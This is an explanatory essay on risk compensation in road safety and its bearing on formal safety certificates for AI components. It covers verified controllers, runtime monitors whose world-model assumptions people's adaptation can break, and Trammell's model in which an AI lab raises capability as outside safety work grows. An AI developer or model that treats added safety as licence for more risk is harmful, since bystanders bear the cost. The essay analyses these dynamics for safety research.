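# When people change their behavior in response to safety measures, and whether safety certificates for AI components meet the conditions

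## What do behavioral adaptation and a formal safety certificate mean?

Behavioral adaptation is any change in behavior that follows a safety measure and that the measure's designers did not intend. Researchers have studied it mostly on the road. In an early example, Gibson and Crooks (1938) remarked in a footnote to *A theoretical field-analysis of automobile driving* that more efficient brakes "will not in themselves make driving the automobile any safer".

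They explain this in terms of two stretches of road ahead of the car. The "field" is the open road that the car can safely enter at a given moment, and the "minimum stopping zone" is the shorter stretch within which it could stop. Drivers try to keep the field comfortably larger than the zone. Better brakes shrink the zone, but drivers soon learn this and return to the same ratio of field to zone as before.

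As an invented example, suppose a car at 80 km/h needs 50 m to stop, ignoring reaction time, and its driver likes to have 100 m of clear road ahead, a ratio of two. New brakes cut the stopping distance to 40 m. If the driver changes nothing, the ratio rises to 2.5. But a driver who was content with two can return to it by accepting 80 m of clear road, which cuts the spare road beyond the stopping point from 50 m to 40 m. Or the driver can keep the 100 m and speed up to about 89 km/h, where the car again needs 50 m to stop because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Any collision is then likely to be harder.

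Drivers don't have to be reckless to behave this way. Keeping a wider margin takes more time, and they were satisfied with the old one. But the remark is deduced from a theory and holds only if the ratio stays constant. Drivers who let the ratio rise a little when the car improves keep part of the safety gain.

### Adaptation, risk compensation and moral hazard

A widely used definition of behavioral adaptation comes from the OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990), in which an international group of experts reviewed what happens after safety improvements to roads and vehicles. It defines adaptation as behavior that follows a change to the road system and that the people who made the change did not intend. For example, drivers adapt to a speed camera if they speed up once they are past it. Slowing down for the camera doesn't count, because that is what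 the camera is for.

The definition leaves the direction open. A driver whom the click of a seat belt reminds of crashes, and who then drives more gently, has adapted too. In practice, as Vrolix (2006), in *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety*, notes, the literature dwells on the harmful side. That harmful side is risk compensation: people take more risk because they are, or feel, better protected. James Hedlund, in a lecture to injury-prevention researchers in 2000, put the hypothesis as people "using up" the added safety through riskier actions. (Risk homeostasis, Gerald Wilde's theory that people restore the level of risk they are willing to accept, is a stronger claim.)

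In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, the physicist Leonard Evans (1991) proposed replacing "risk compensation" as the name for the whole subject with "human behavior feedback". He thought the older term was too narrow for the range of reactions researchers had found, but his stronger objection was that it builds an explanation into the name. An observer can measure whether drivers go faster round a bend after a change of tires, but the claim that they do so because they feel safer is a theory, and they may simply enjoy the grip. The broad term, behavioral adaptation, doesn't assume a cause, so it is the right one when the cause is unknown.

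Moral hazard is taking less care because someone else bears the loss. The term comes from insurance. Vrolix gives the example of car insurance, which shields drivers from the financial consequences of an accident, so accidents seem less serious and drivers may become less careful. A cyclist who rides faster because of a helmet is compensating for risk, because the cyclist would still suffer any head injury. Moral hazard would be leaving the bicycle unlocked because the insurer will replace it.

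Writers do not always distinguish the two. Wagner and Merk (2019), in *Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering*, complain that people use "moral hazard" for the worry that cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight would weaken efforts to cut emissions, though economists usually mean bad incentives between two parties, such as an insurer and its customer. The economist Thomas Traynor, in *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities*, writes of a "moral hazard response" to product safety rules. His usage has some justification, because if a rule reduces the user's own loss in an accident and the user then takes less care, some of the harm can fall on bystanders.

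The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A firm that buys a certified part might relax its own checks because it believes the part is safer, and relax them further because it expects the supplier to pay if something goes wrong. Changing who is liable would address the second motive but might not affect the first.

### What a formal safety certificate establishes

A formal safety certificate is a checkable proof, or a proven bound, that a system meets a stated safety specification, given a stated model of the world. The fullest account of the idea for AI is a position paper, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024). It argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a safety-critical system, because testers can miss serious failures and the conditions of use can drift from test conditions. It proposes building AI systems around a world model,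 a safety specification and a verifier.

Suppose a warehouse robot carries shelves among human workers. A neural network plans its route, and nobody can prove much about the network. A small controller between the network and the wheels can cut the speed. The safety specification is a mathematical description of which effects are acceptable. Here it is a single rule that the robot moves at 0.5 m/s or less whenever a person is within 3 m.

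The world model describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings and sets out the assumptions the proof can use. For example, the assumptions might be that the robot's top speed is 2 m/s and that its brakes slow it by at least 1 m/s every second. They might also be that the sensors detect anyone within 8 m, the controller reacts within 0.2 seconds, and people walk at up to 1.6 m/s.

The verifier is the procedure that connects the two. In the worst case, a worker walks straight at a robot that is moving at full speed. The robot covers 0.4 m before the controller reacts, and another 1.9 m in the 1.5 seconds it needs to slow to 0.5 m/s. In those 1.7 seconds, the worker covers 2.7 m. Together they close about 5 m of the original 8 m gap, so the robot reaches the permitted speed just as the gap shrinks to 3 m. A real verifier has to prove this for every situation the model allows, which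 a long series of trials cannot do.

The proof guarantees that the robot keeps to the rule if the floor, the brakes, the sensors and the people are as the model describes. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than a hundred AI scientists and policy people, likewise describes formal verification as giving a complete guarantee "given specified assumptions". It also separates verification (did I build the system right?) from validation (did I build the right system?). No proof about the controller can settle whether 0.5 m/s at 3 m is slow enough to protect anybody, because that is a question of validation.

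Where a full proof is out of reach, Dalrymple and colleagues accept weaker guarantees, such as a proven upper limit on the probability of breaking the rule. They also show how uncertainty about the world model weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system that provably meets the specification in the model will meet it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n over n steps. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step and ten steps a second, n reaches 100,000 in under three hours, and the guaranteed probability falls to about 90 percent, though the robot may well do better.

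Such a certificate can realistically cover a component, like the robot's speed controller, inside an AI system that is mostly uncertified. Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that current methods could not give strong assurance about the behavior of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models, though a guarantee might cover some modules of a larger system. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) still treats world models that agents can learn and engineers can formally analyze as a research goal, with encouraging results on parts of it. The nearer prospects on Dalrymple and colleagues' list are narrow: a machine that provably nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens.

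### Three forms of certificate

The same piece of mathematics can reach people in very different ways, or not reach them at all.

A developer can keep the proof in its technical files. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Dalrymple and colleagues note that a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, so people need to understand only that program. Engineers and auditors will know about the proof, but the operator, the person who uses or supervises the system at work, may never hear of it.

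A published certificate or mark is meant for outsiders. Dalrymple and colleagues count this openness among the main benefits of their approach, because regulators and the public can dispute the assumptions, and parties who do not trust one another can check the same certificate, much as states verify one another's compliance with nuclear treaties. This works if the assumptions accompany the certificate, but a mark on the robot's casing has no room for them. An integrator, the firm that builds the component into a larger system, could easily read "formally verified" on a data sheet and never see the assumption that people walk at up to 1.6 m/s.

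A runtime monitor is software that checks each action while the system runs and blocks the forbidden ones. In the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues, the verifier has to approve any output before it affects the world, either in advance or while the system runs. Workers in the warehouse would notice a monitor without reading anything, because the robot would slow down whenever they came close. Monitors can also check the assumptions themselves. One on the robot could measure how fast people approach and trigger a stop when somebody runs. But stopping is not always safe. A self-driving car cannot just switch off its controller at speed, so Dalrymple and colleagues also want a trustworthy backup system that can bring the car to a safe state.

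A single component may have a proof on file, a mark on the casing and a monitor inside. Whether people adapt their behavior to any of these depends partly on whether they come across it, because the first of the four conditions Hedlund proposed is that a person knows the measure is there.

### People among the assumptions

The robot proof assumes that people approach at 1.6 m/s or less. Suppose the engineers measured this correctly before the robots arrived. After some months, the workers have learned that the robots always slow down for them, and a few begin to jog across the aisles at 3 m/s. In the 1.7 seconds that the robot needs to slow down, a jogging worker covers 5.1 m instead of 2.7 m, and the gap is down to about 0.6 m by the time the robot reaches the permitted speed. The robot breaks the rule for much of that approach. The proof is still valid, but one of its assumptions has stopped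 being true because the robot was safe. The workers have adapted as the driver with the new brakes did, except that they are in front of the machine rather than operating it.

Dalrymple and colleagues raise the same difficulty about road tests. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, one may infer that it probably fails less than once in a million miles under the same conditions. That inference might no longer hold if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. A proof has the same weakness if its world model includes people, which Dalrymple and colleagues expect will often be necessary. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), which is about learned predictive models, notes that people also adapt on a shorter timescale, changing their movements in response to a robot's path, so the model has to predict their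 reactions as well as their positions.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a partial answer, in which the model specifies a set of possible behaviors instead of predicting what people will do, and the verifier must check the rule against every behavior in the set. The robot proof already does this for all walking speeds up to 1.6 m/s, and the engineers could raise the limit to 3 m/s. But with the same sensors and brakes, the proof would then hold only if the robot's top speed dropped from 2 m/s to about 1.5 m/s. A more cautious model of people covers more adaptation, but it makes the warehouse's deliveries slower. Somebody also has to decide in advance how far the adaptation might go.

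Other behavior never enters the model. For example, a worker may duck under a raised shelf because the robot has slowed to a crawl, or a manager may remove the barrier between the robots' aisle and the packing tables or put twice as many people on the floor. The robot still keeps to its speed limit and every assumption of the proof may still be true, so a monitor that checks the assumptions would find nothing wrong, but more people could get hurt. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model must cover all future effects relevant to the safety specification, but a specification that mentions only speed leaves out the raised shelf and the missing barrier.

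## Why might people give back all of a safety gain, or only part?

Gibson and Crooks expected drivers to use up the whole benefit of better brakes. The psychologist Gerald Wilde later held that people in general do the same with safety gains in the long run. The economist Sam Peltzman instead treated safety as one of several things people want, so in his view they might give back a little of the gain or a great deal.

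### Wilde's loop

Wilde (1982) argued in *The Theory of Risk Homeostasis* that a population's accident rate ultimately depends only on its target risk, the level of risk people are willing to accept for the benefits of an activity. Wilde's account in the ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) describes a loop that keeps bringing the accident rate back to this level.

Suppose the drivers in a town accept ten crashes per million hours of driving, and have about that many. The council then straightens the main road, which would cut the rate to six if nobody drove differently. Drivers judge the risk on the new road from things like the look of the bends and what they hear about crashes, and compare it with the risk they are willing to take. Since the road now feels safer than it needs to, they adjust, perhaps by driving faster or by setting out on a foggy night when they would once have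 waited. Every adjustment carries some chance of a crash, and all the drivers' actions over a year together produce the town's accident rate.

After a delay, that rate changes how dangerous the surviving drivers think the road is. If they have sped up too much and the rate has climbed to twelve, they hear of more crashes and slow down. If it is still at eight, they keep speeding up. The rate settles only when it reaches ten.

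Wilde compares this to a thermostat. Opening a window cools the room for a while, but the heating runs until the room is back at the set temperature. A sluggish furnace makes the temperature swing more widely around the setting without changing the average, and Wilde thinks drivers who are slow to notice or respond to a change in risk have the same effect on risk. A thermometer that always reads two degrees too high does change the average, and it corresponds to a population that consistently overestimates or underestimates its risk.

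According to Vrolix, the typical example in the literature is Sweden's change from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967. Deaths and injuries dropped at once, but accident rates returned to their earlier levels within about a year. According to Wilde, drivers at first thought the roads were more dangerous than they were, then corrected this belief through delayed feedback.

Wilde expects the number of accidents per hour on the road to stay constant, averaged over time, but accidents per kilometer can fall. If the town's drivers used to average 50 km/h and crash ten times per million hours, they crashed 0.2 times per million kilometers. If they now average 62.5 km/h and still crash ten times per million hours, the rate per million kilometers is a fifth lower, at 0.16. They travel further each hour for the same risk. Wilde accepts gains of this kind, and expects people to turn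 most engineering improvements into speed, mobility or output.

He also applies the claim to accidents per head of population. This is a problem because accidents per head and accidents per hour on the road can change by different amounts. If people double their hours on the road while accidents per head stay level, accidents per hour halve.

The target is set outside the loop, like the setting on a thermostat. It depends on the benefits and costs people expect from risky behavior and from cautious behavior. A bonus for early delivery or a safety harness that chafes raises a truck driver's target, while higher speeding fines or a rebate for a year without an accident lowers it.

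Wilde therefore has most hope for rewards. The ILO Encyclopaedia quotes a literature review by McAfee and Winn in which every study found that incentives or feedback improved safety at work, at least in the short term. This is weak evidence for the theory, since almost any theory implies that people will be more careful when an employer pays them to be.

### Protection as a price cut

Peltzman's 1975 study of American car-safety rules, best known for its crash data, also modeled a rational driver. Drivers in the model want "driving intensity" (speed, thrills and the like), but more of it raises their chance of dying. A padded dashboard reduces the chance of death at every speed, so each extra bit of speed adds less risk than before. The model therefore predicts that drivers will usually choose more intensity, just as people usually buy more of something when its price falls.

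*Beneficial safety decreases* (Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, 2010) describes the result as two opposing effects. The measure reduces the loss from an accident, but the driver hurries more, which makes an accident more likely. Peltzman's model does not settle which effect is larger.

To see how the amount can vary, suppose a driver dislikes both time on the road and harm from crashes. Trip time is inversely proportional to the speed v, and the chance of a crash is proportional to v². The driver picks the speed that minimizes a/v + hv², where a is the weight on time and h the weight on harm. That speed is the cube root of a/(2h). A new seat belt then halves the harm in any crash, which halves h. The driver goes 26 percent faster, and crashes become 59 percent more frequent. Because each crash does half as much harm, the driver's expected harm falls by 21 percent instead of 50.

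If the chance of a crash rises with the fourth power of speed instead, the driver speeds up by only 15 percent but ends up just 13 percent safer. Both drivers are equally rational. Pedestrians are worse off in either case, because the cars go faster and the seat belt doesn't protect them.

The extra intensity can take forms other than speed. In a 1982 extension that Vrolix mentions, Orr counted letting small children stand in the front seat, lending the car to teenagers, and driving when tired or drunk.

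Vrolix also presents a version by Dulisse (1997), in which the safety measure works more like a gift than a price cut. Drivers receive extra safety and can trade it for other things they want, such as speed, at the same rate as before. People who are given money usually spend some of it on each of the things they like, and drivers who treat safety this way will keep part of the gain. A price cut can have a stronger effect. When flights become half as expensive, some people fly three times as often and spend more on flights overall. If drivers respond that strongly when speeding becomes less dangerous, the measure leaves them in more danger than before.

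The economist Kip Viscusi examined this possibility in 1984 with a model close to Peltzman's. According to Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz, he found that a measure can backfire only if, at the old level of expected loss, an extra bit of care prevents less harm than it did before. He thought this condition was hard to meet, though conceivable if people misjudge the probabilities.

### Evans's feedback parameter

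In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, Evans puts all these outcomes on one scale:

actual change in safety = (1 + f) × engineering effect

The engineering effect is the change the measure would bring if nobody changed their behavior, and f is the feedback parameter. The scale has five ranges.

| Feedback parameter | Result | What a 20 percent gain could become | An example from Evans |
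|---|---|---|---|
| f above 0 | More safety than expected | 30 percent (f = 0.5) | The American 55 mph limit of 1974: crash rates also fell on roads it did not affect, though other causes are possible |
| f = 0 | As expected | 20 percent | Beams inside car doors, which most drivers do not know about |
| f between −1 and 0 | Partial offset | 8 percent (f = −0.6) | Studded tires: drivers took a bend faster but kept a wider margin against skidding |
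| f = −1 | No change | 0 | Compulsory vehicle inspection, for which studies had shown no clear benefit |
| f below −1 | Less safety than before | −10 percent (f = −1.5) | Painted crosswalks, where cars hit about twice as many pedestrians for the number crossing |

The driver with the new seat belt has an f of about −0.6. Under Wilde's theory, f is −1 in the long run unless the target moves. But the value depends on whether crashes are counted per hour or per kilometer. In the town with the straightened road, the engineering effect was a 40 percent fall in crashes. Drivers gave all of it back per hour, so f is −1, but they kept a 20 percent fall per kilometer, which makes f −0.5. Two researchers using different measures could therefore disagree about whether the same drivers offset the whole gain.

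The formula also covers changes that people expect to be harmful. Sweden's switch had a negative engineering effect, but its actual effect was positive for a while, which again puts f below −1. Evans presents the formula only as a classification. It does not explain why f takes a particular value, and researchers can find that value only after the measure is in use, usually with great difficulty.

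Evans allows that models of a driver who weighs time against harm offer insight into partial offset. Such a driver gives up some of the new safety for a shorter trip and keeps the rest. But he doubts that people drive this way. People amble to their cars after work, and he finds it implausible that they start trading seconds against the risk of death once inside. He also mentions a survey in Kuwait one August in which 30 percent of car occupants were driving around just to keep cool in the air conditioning.

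### When a rational response makes things worse

In 2024 the economist Philip Trammell showed with a small model that a rational person can give back all of a safety gain or more. His running example is an AI lab, but the same algebra applies to any activity that either succeeds or ends in disaster.

People outside the lab do an amount S of safety work. The lab sees S and chooses C, which represents both how capable its system is and how widely the system is deployed. The system proves safe with probability e^(−C/S) and otherwise causes an existential catastrophe. More safety work raises the probability that it proves safe, while more capability or wider deployment lowers it. The lab's payoff is C + k if the system proves safe and 0 if there is a catastrophe.

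The constant k is the value the lab places on life without AI, compared with a catastrophe. If k is positive, the lab prefers life without AI to a catastrophe, which Trammell takes to be the typical case. If k is zero, the lab thinks the two are equally bad, and if k is negative, it thinks life without AI is worse. One unit of C is the increase in capability that adds one unit to the lab's payoff, so k = 1 means that the lab values life without AI as much as the first unit of capability.

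The lab's expected payoff is

e^(−C/S) × (C + k)

and its derivative with respect to C is

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S].

The bracket is zero when C = S − k. Another unit of capability is worth the added risk only below that point. (If S is smaller than k, the lab builds nothing.) Substituting S − k for C gives a survival probability of e^(−1 + k/S). As S grows, k/S shrinks toward zero, so more safety work lowers the chance of survival if k is positive, raises it if k is negative, and leaves it unchanged if k is zero.

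The table below shows the effect of doubling S from 2 to 4. The last column gives f, calculated by applying Evans's formula to the probability of catastrophe.

| Case | C chosen, before and after | Survival before | Survival if C stayed the same | Survival after | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 1, then 3 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.47 | −1.78 |
| k = 0 | 2, then 4 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.37 | −1 |
| k = −1 | 3, then 5 | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.29 | −0.75 |
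| k = 1, C at most 1 | 1, then 1 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |

Doubling S halves the risk that comes with each unit of capability. The lab with k = 0 doubles its capability, which returns it to its original level of risk. The lab with k = −1 had already chosen a lot of capability because it had little to lose, so it adds only two-thirds more. The lab with k = 1 had been holding back to protect a life it valued. It now triples its capability, and its total risk rises, like the traveler who spends more on flights after the price falls.

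This choice is rational for the lab, because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. The extra capability is worth more to it than the lost safety. But anyone who shares the risk and gets none of the benefit is worse off.

Trammell uses the history of flight to make the result more intuitive. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, and fewer people would die in crashes than do now. Early safety improvements made flying common, which led to more crashes. Once planes were widely used, further improvements made each flight much less likely to crash, because people had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

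The last row of the table describes that later stage. If the lab gains nothing from going beyond C = 1, it has already reached that limit at S = 2, and added capability no longer offsets further safety work. At S = 1, the same lab would have built nothing and been certain to survive. So as S rises from 1 to 2 to 4 to 8, the chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.61 and then climbs to 0.78 and 0.88. Trammell infers that people compensate most where fear of an accident makes them hold back a lot. He expects more compensation from racing drivers, who can win by going slightly faster, than from airline pilots. The algebra does not show how much AI developers are holding back.

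The model also leaves out the possibility that a lab will do less safety work when it sees outsiders doing more, which could matter in practice.

The exact figures and the rule C = S − k depend on the particular survival function that Trammell chose, but the pattern across positive, zero and negative k is more general. It holds whenever a safety improvement lets the lab multiply its capability by some factor without changing its odds of survival, as long as some finite amount of capability is best for the lab. For instance, if the survival probability is 1 − C²/S, a lab with k = 0 always chooses a survival probability of two-thirds, while one with k = 1 drops from 0.85 to 0.81 when S goes from 2 to 4. Trammell also offers S/(C + S) as an example, but there the payoff keeps rising with C whenever S is greater than k, so a lab with no limit on its capability would keep increasing it.

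Another kind of safety work can avoid this loss entirely. Suppose the work halves the risk of the first unit of capability and leaves every further unit as risky as before. The lab with k = 1, which had chosen C = 1, now has no reason to go further, even though the model puts no limit on C. Its chance of survival rises from 0.61 to 0.78. Trammell therefore advises that, other things being equal, safety work should focus on systems that would be deployed anyway, rather than on more powerful ones that would otherwise be kept off the market out of fear.

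### When people misjudge the gain

So far we have assumed that the lab knows its risk exactly. Vrolix describes a theory by Klebelsberg in which the outcome depends on the difference between objective safety and subjective safety, which is how safe people feel. If a road authority clears the view at a junction and drivers' sense of safety rises more than their actual safety, accidents can increase.

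In Trammell's model, the effect of a safety improvement depends on whether a lab misjudges how safe things are or how much safer they have become. A lab with k = 1 that always believes S is twice its true value chooses too much capability from the start. Its chance of survival is 0.22 at S = 2 and 0.17 at S = 4. Constant optimism does much of the harm here, and the safety improvement adds little. If a lab instead judges S = 2 correctly but then believes S has quadrupled when it has only doubled, it raises C from 1 to 7, and its chance of survival falls from 0.61 to 0.17.

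When people misjudge risk, a less safe environment can even be better for them. In Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz's model, people choose how much risk of harm to accept for a better chance of some benefit, but they underestimate the risk. The error is largest for middling risks and small for very low and very high ones. A regulator who makes the environment somewhat less safe, and visibly so, may then push people toward a risk they judge more accurately and leave them better off by their own standards. Grüne-Yanoff and Rosencrantz prove that such cases can exist, but how common they are is an empirical question.

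### Could any accident figures refute Wilde?

According to Masliah's *A Primer on Risk Compensation*, Rune Elvik objected in 2004 that risk homeostasis can explain any finding. If accidents stay level after a safety measure, the theory appears to be confirmed, and if they fall, it can still fit the result by assuming that people's target level of risk has changed.

Even Adams, who is sympathetic to the theory, calls it "plausible but untestable" in *Risk homeostasis and the purpose of safety regulation*. Nobody can measure target risk, and no single index covers all accident loss. Without such an index, a researcher who finds too many or too few deaths in one place can always suppose that deaths elsewhere make up the difference. In the ILO Encyclopaedia, for example, Wilde imagines a cigarette that is half as deadly. Smokers smoke twice as many, other people take up the habit, and deaths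 from smoking rise. But Wilde then expects people to give up other unhealthy habits, so that total deaths from lifestyle stay about the same.

Evans thinks the data have refuted the theory. In *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* he notes that deaths per unit of distance on one class of American rural road were more than nine times those on urban Interstates. Even if Interstate traffic moved 50% faster, deaths per hour of travel would still be six times as high on the rural roads. For all American roads, deaths per unit of distance were more than ten times as high in 1921 as in 1988. These figures are strong evidence against the version of the theory in which people have a fixed target level of risk. The complaint that the theory is untestable applies to a different version, in which the target can change to fit any data.

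Wilde answered both objections. The comparison between roads is compatible with his claim, which concerns everything road users do across a whole jurisdiction, since people may well take more risk on one road than on another. The long decline since 1921 is harder to dismiss in this way. In *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis* (1986), Wilde argued that seven cases put forward by Evans did not justify rejecting the theory, and that some of the data were consistent with it or in error. His earlier *Critical issues in risk homeostasis theory* (1982) discussed whether the theory could be verified.

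The best reply to Elvik comes from the four costs and benefits. Wilde held that accident rates can change permanently, but only when people's reasons for taking risks change. Researchers can observe many of those reasons, such as fines, wages and insurance rebates, without looking at accidents. They could then predict that a rebate for accident-free driving will produce a lasting fall in crashes per hour and that a straighter road will not.

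That would be a real test only if somebody wrote down the prediction first. Wilde's use of unemployment shows how easily the explanation can come after the data instead. He finds no downward trend in traffic accidents per head over the twentieth century after allowing for periods of high unemployment, when, he says, the target was lower. He may be right, since people without work have less reason to hurry. But unless he can say in advance how far a given rise in unemployment lowers the target, he can use unemployment to explain almost any dip in the figures. A safety measure may also change the four costs and benefits by itself, as when a straight road makes speed more enjoyable.

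A simulation study by Hoyes, in *Risk homeostasis theory*, illustrates the same looseness. It reports support for the theory because participants overcompensated for a change in risk on specific driving behaviors. But the theory predicts that people return to the same overall level of risk, so overcompensation fits it only if other behavior made up the difference.

Another difficulty is that crashes are rare. *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless), a published debate, includes the argument against Wilde that people cannot hold a risk constant when they so seldom experience it. Most drivers would go years without a crash to learn from.

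A rival theory by Näätänen and Summala does not assume a target level of risk. As *A computational model for driver's cognitive state, visual perception and intermittent attention* summarizes it, driving is mostly routine, and drivers feel no risk as long as things go as they expect. They keep safety margins, such as the time gap to the car ahead, at a level that feels comfortable and still gets them where they are going. Better brakes or more grip would change how comfortable a given gap feels, so drivers would probably use some of the improvement. They would have no such reason to respond to a stronger beam inside the door, which doesn't change how any gap feels.

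## How much of the gain do people give back in practice?

The OECD set up its expert group on behavioral adaptation because of a dispute over seat belts. When Britain was about to make belts compulsory, John Adams warned that belted drivers would feel safer and drive more dangerously, and that extra deaths among pedestrians and cyclists would soon cancel out the lives saved inside cars. According to Pfafferott, in *Behavioural Adaptation to Vehicle Design*, Adams took this objection to the House of Commons, and Parliament insisted on rigorous studies alongside the law. The studies came out two years later and did not support his prediction. But governments had limited safety budgets and wanted to know which measures would lose their benefit because drivers changed their behavior.

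The group started work in September 1987 and reviewed research on road design, vehicles, education and enforcement. It concluded that adaptation generally makes a safety measure less effective than expected without eliminating the gain. Pfafferott reproduces its findings on vehicles:

| Measure | Effect on safety | Influence of adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Crash-avoidance features in sporty cars | Negative, if any | Proven |
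| Daytime running lights | Positive | Not proven |
| High-mounted brake lights | Positive | Suggested |
| Studded tires | Positive | Proven |
| Antilock brakes | Not proven | Proven |
| Seat belts | Positive | Not proven, though accident comparisons often raise the suspicion |

The table fits the conclusion only loosely. Studded tires are the one measure with both a benefit and a proven response. The group found a response to antilock brakes but no proven benefit, which could mean that drivers gave back the whole gain. The entry on sporty cars is hard to interpret because people who like to drive fast buy such cars. Pfafferott mentions a German ranking of 70 car models by accidents, adjusted for mileage, in which fast, sporty cars did badly despite good safety equipment. That ranking can't show that the equipment changed how anyone drove.

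### Peltzman's forecast

Fifteen years before the OECD report, Peltzman had concluded that American drivers gave back the whole gain. He studied rules that took effect in 1968 and required seat belts, padded dashboards, dual brakes, stronger windshields and energy-absorbing steering columns. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices.

Peltzman estimated how road deaths per mile between 1947 and 1965 varied with income, the cost of accidents, drinking, speed, the share of young drivers and a time trend. He then used these estimates to forecast what death rates would have been in later years without the safety rules. If the engineers were right and nobody drove differently, actual deaths should have been about a sixth below the forecast.

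Jackson's psychology thesis, *A Simulated Driving Test of Wilde's Risk Homeostasis Theory* (1991), reviews these studies before reporting its own experiment. It reports that the total death rate stayed within 2.4 percent of Peltzman's forecast from 1965 to 1971, and that in 1972 the forecast was 4.7 percent too low. On Evans's scale, that puts f at about −1 or slightly below. Fewer car occupants died than Peltzman had forecast, but more people outside the cars did. Vrolix adds that accidents with only property damage also increased.

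Peltzman's forecast is the weak point of his study. Income, speed and accident costs all changed steadily over the same years, so we cannot tell from the data which of them changed the death rate. An equation can fit the years up to 1965 well and still predict later years badly. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study*, published with a reply from Peltzman, Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction.

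Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other research in which belts and safer car designs had substantially reduced deaths in crashes. In 1981 he analyzed newer data and credited the rules with saving 37,000 lives from 1975 to 1978. That estimate included about 10,600 people outside the cars. Dual brakes might save some pedestrians, but padded dashboards and seat belts cannot, so the estimate probably reflected something besides the rules. Robertson had also included trucks, to which the rules did not apply. According to Jackson, when Orr left the trucks out, the estimate of occupants saved dropped from 26,500 to between 700 and 5,900.

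*Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) extended the data to 1981 and controlled for factors such as car weight and the share of driving on rural roads. It found some offsetting behavior, but the engineering effect appeared to "swamp" it. The rise in pedestrian and cyclist deaths was much too small to cancel the fall in occupant deaths. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's own model on richer data and found little or no offset. In Sweden, Lindgren and Stuart used a method close to Peltzman's and found that occupant deaths had fallen well below the forecast.

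Most of these analyses lack a comparison group. Canada provided one in the late 1970s, when some provinces made seat belts compulsory and others did not. According to Jackson, Jonah and Lawson forecast occupant deaths for both groups of provinces. The forecasts were too high in both, and in three of the years they were further off in the provinces with no law. A researcher who had looked only at the provinces with a law would have credited it with the whole gap between forecast and actual deaths. This problem weakens Robertson's finding that lives were saved as much as Peltzman's finding that none were. Peltzman's result is therefore poor evidence for full offset, and the later work is better evidence that some gain remained than it is for the size of that gain.

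### Why pedestrian deaths matter

Suppose occupant deaths fall by 20 percent after a belt law. The law might have had an engineering effect of 20 percent with no change in driving, or an engineering effect of 30 percent with faster driving that offset a third of it. The death count is consistent with both, so a researcher needs an independent estimate of the engineering effect to tell them apart.

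Pedestrian deaths are the clearest place to look for risk compensation, because seat belts don't protect pedestrians. If these deaths rise after a belt law and nothing else has changed, drivers must have become more dangerous. But that is a large assumption, since pedestrian deaths also depend on the weather, how much people walk and chance, and in most rich countries there are far fewer of them than occupant deaths. In Robertson's analysis, the rules appeared to save pedestrians, although they should have had hardly any effect on them. A statistical model that can produce a false decrease in deaths could just as easily produce a false increase.

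Pedestrians also matter because they face the faster cars without the belt's protection. A measure could therefore reduce total deaths while putting some people in more danger, and Evans's formula would not show this when applied to total deaths. The formula cannot be applied to pedestrians alone, because the belt's engineering effect on them is zero and the formula then gives zero for any value of f.

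### Seat-belt laws

A seat belt law is easier to study than the 1968 rules because it concerns one device and starts on a known day. Britain's took effect on January 31, 1983, after which about 91 percent of the people it covered wore belts. Harvey and Durbin analyzed monthly casualties from 1969 to the end of 1984 in *The effects of seat belt legislation on British road casualties* (1986), using a model that allowed for trends, seasons, traffic and petrol prices. According to Vrolix, they found that casualties among car drivers fell by 23 percent, while deaths rose by 7.8 percent among pedestrians and 13.4 percent among cyclists.

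This looks like the pattern Adams had predicted, but Harvey and Durbin were careful not to blame the law. Their model compares one country before and after a single date, so anything else that changed in early 1983 could be mistaken for an effect of seat belts. *The Effects of Mandatory Seatbelt Use in Great Britain* reports that the changes among other road users were within normal seasonal and yearly variation, and that the fall in front-seat deaths matched expectations.

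Adams tried a better comparison, between pedestrians and cyclists hit by vehicles whose drivers now had to wear belts and those hit by exempt vehicles. After the law, the covered vehicles accounted for a larger share of the fatal crashes, as one would expect if belted drivers had become less careful. But when Shannon and Szatmari repeated the analysis in 1994 and allowed for how far each kind of vehicle was driven, part of the increase disappeared.

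American states adopted their seat belt laws at different times, which gives researchers more to compare. In *Risk reduction or risk compensation*, Evans and Graham (1991) used deaths in all 50 states from 1975 to 1987. (This Evans is the economist W. N. Evans, not the Leonard Evans of the feedback parameter.) They used each state as its own baseline, so lasting differences between states do not distort the result. Vrolix reports that occupant deaths fell by about 8 percent. In states where police could fine an unbelted driver only after stopping the car for something else, deaths rose by 3.4 percent among motorcyclists, 8.7 percent among pedestrians and 14.3 percent among cyclists.

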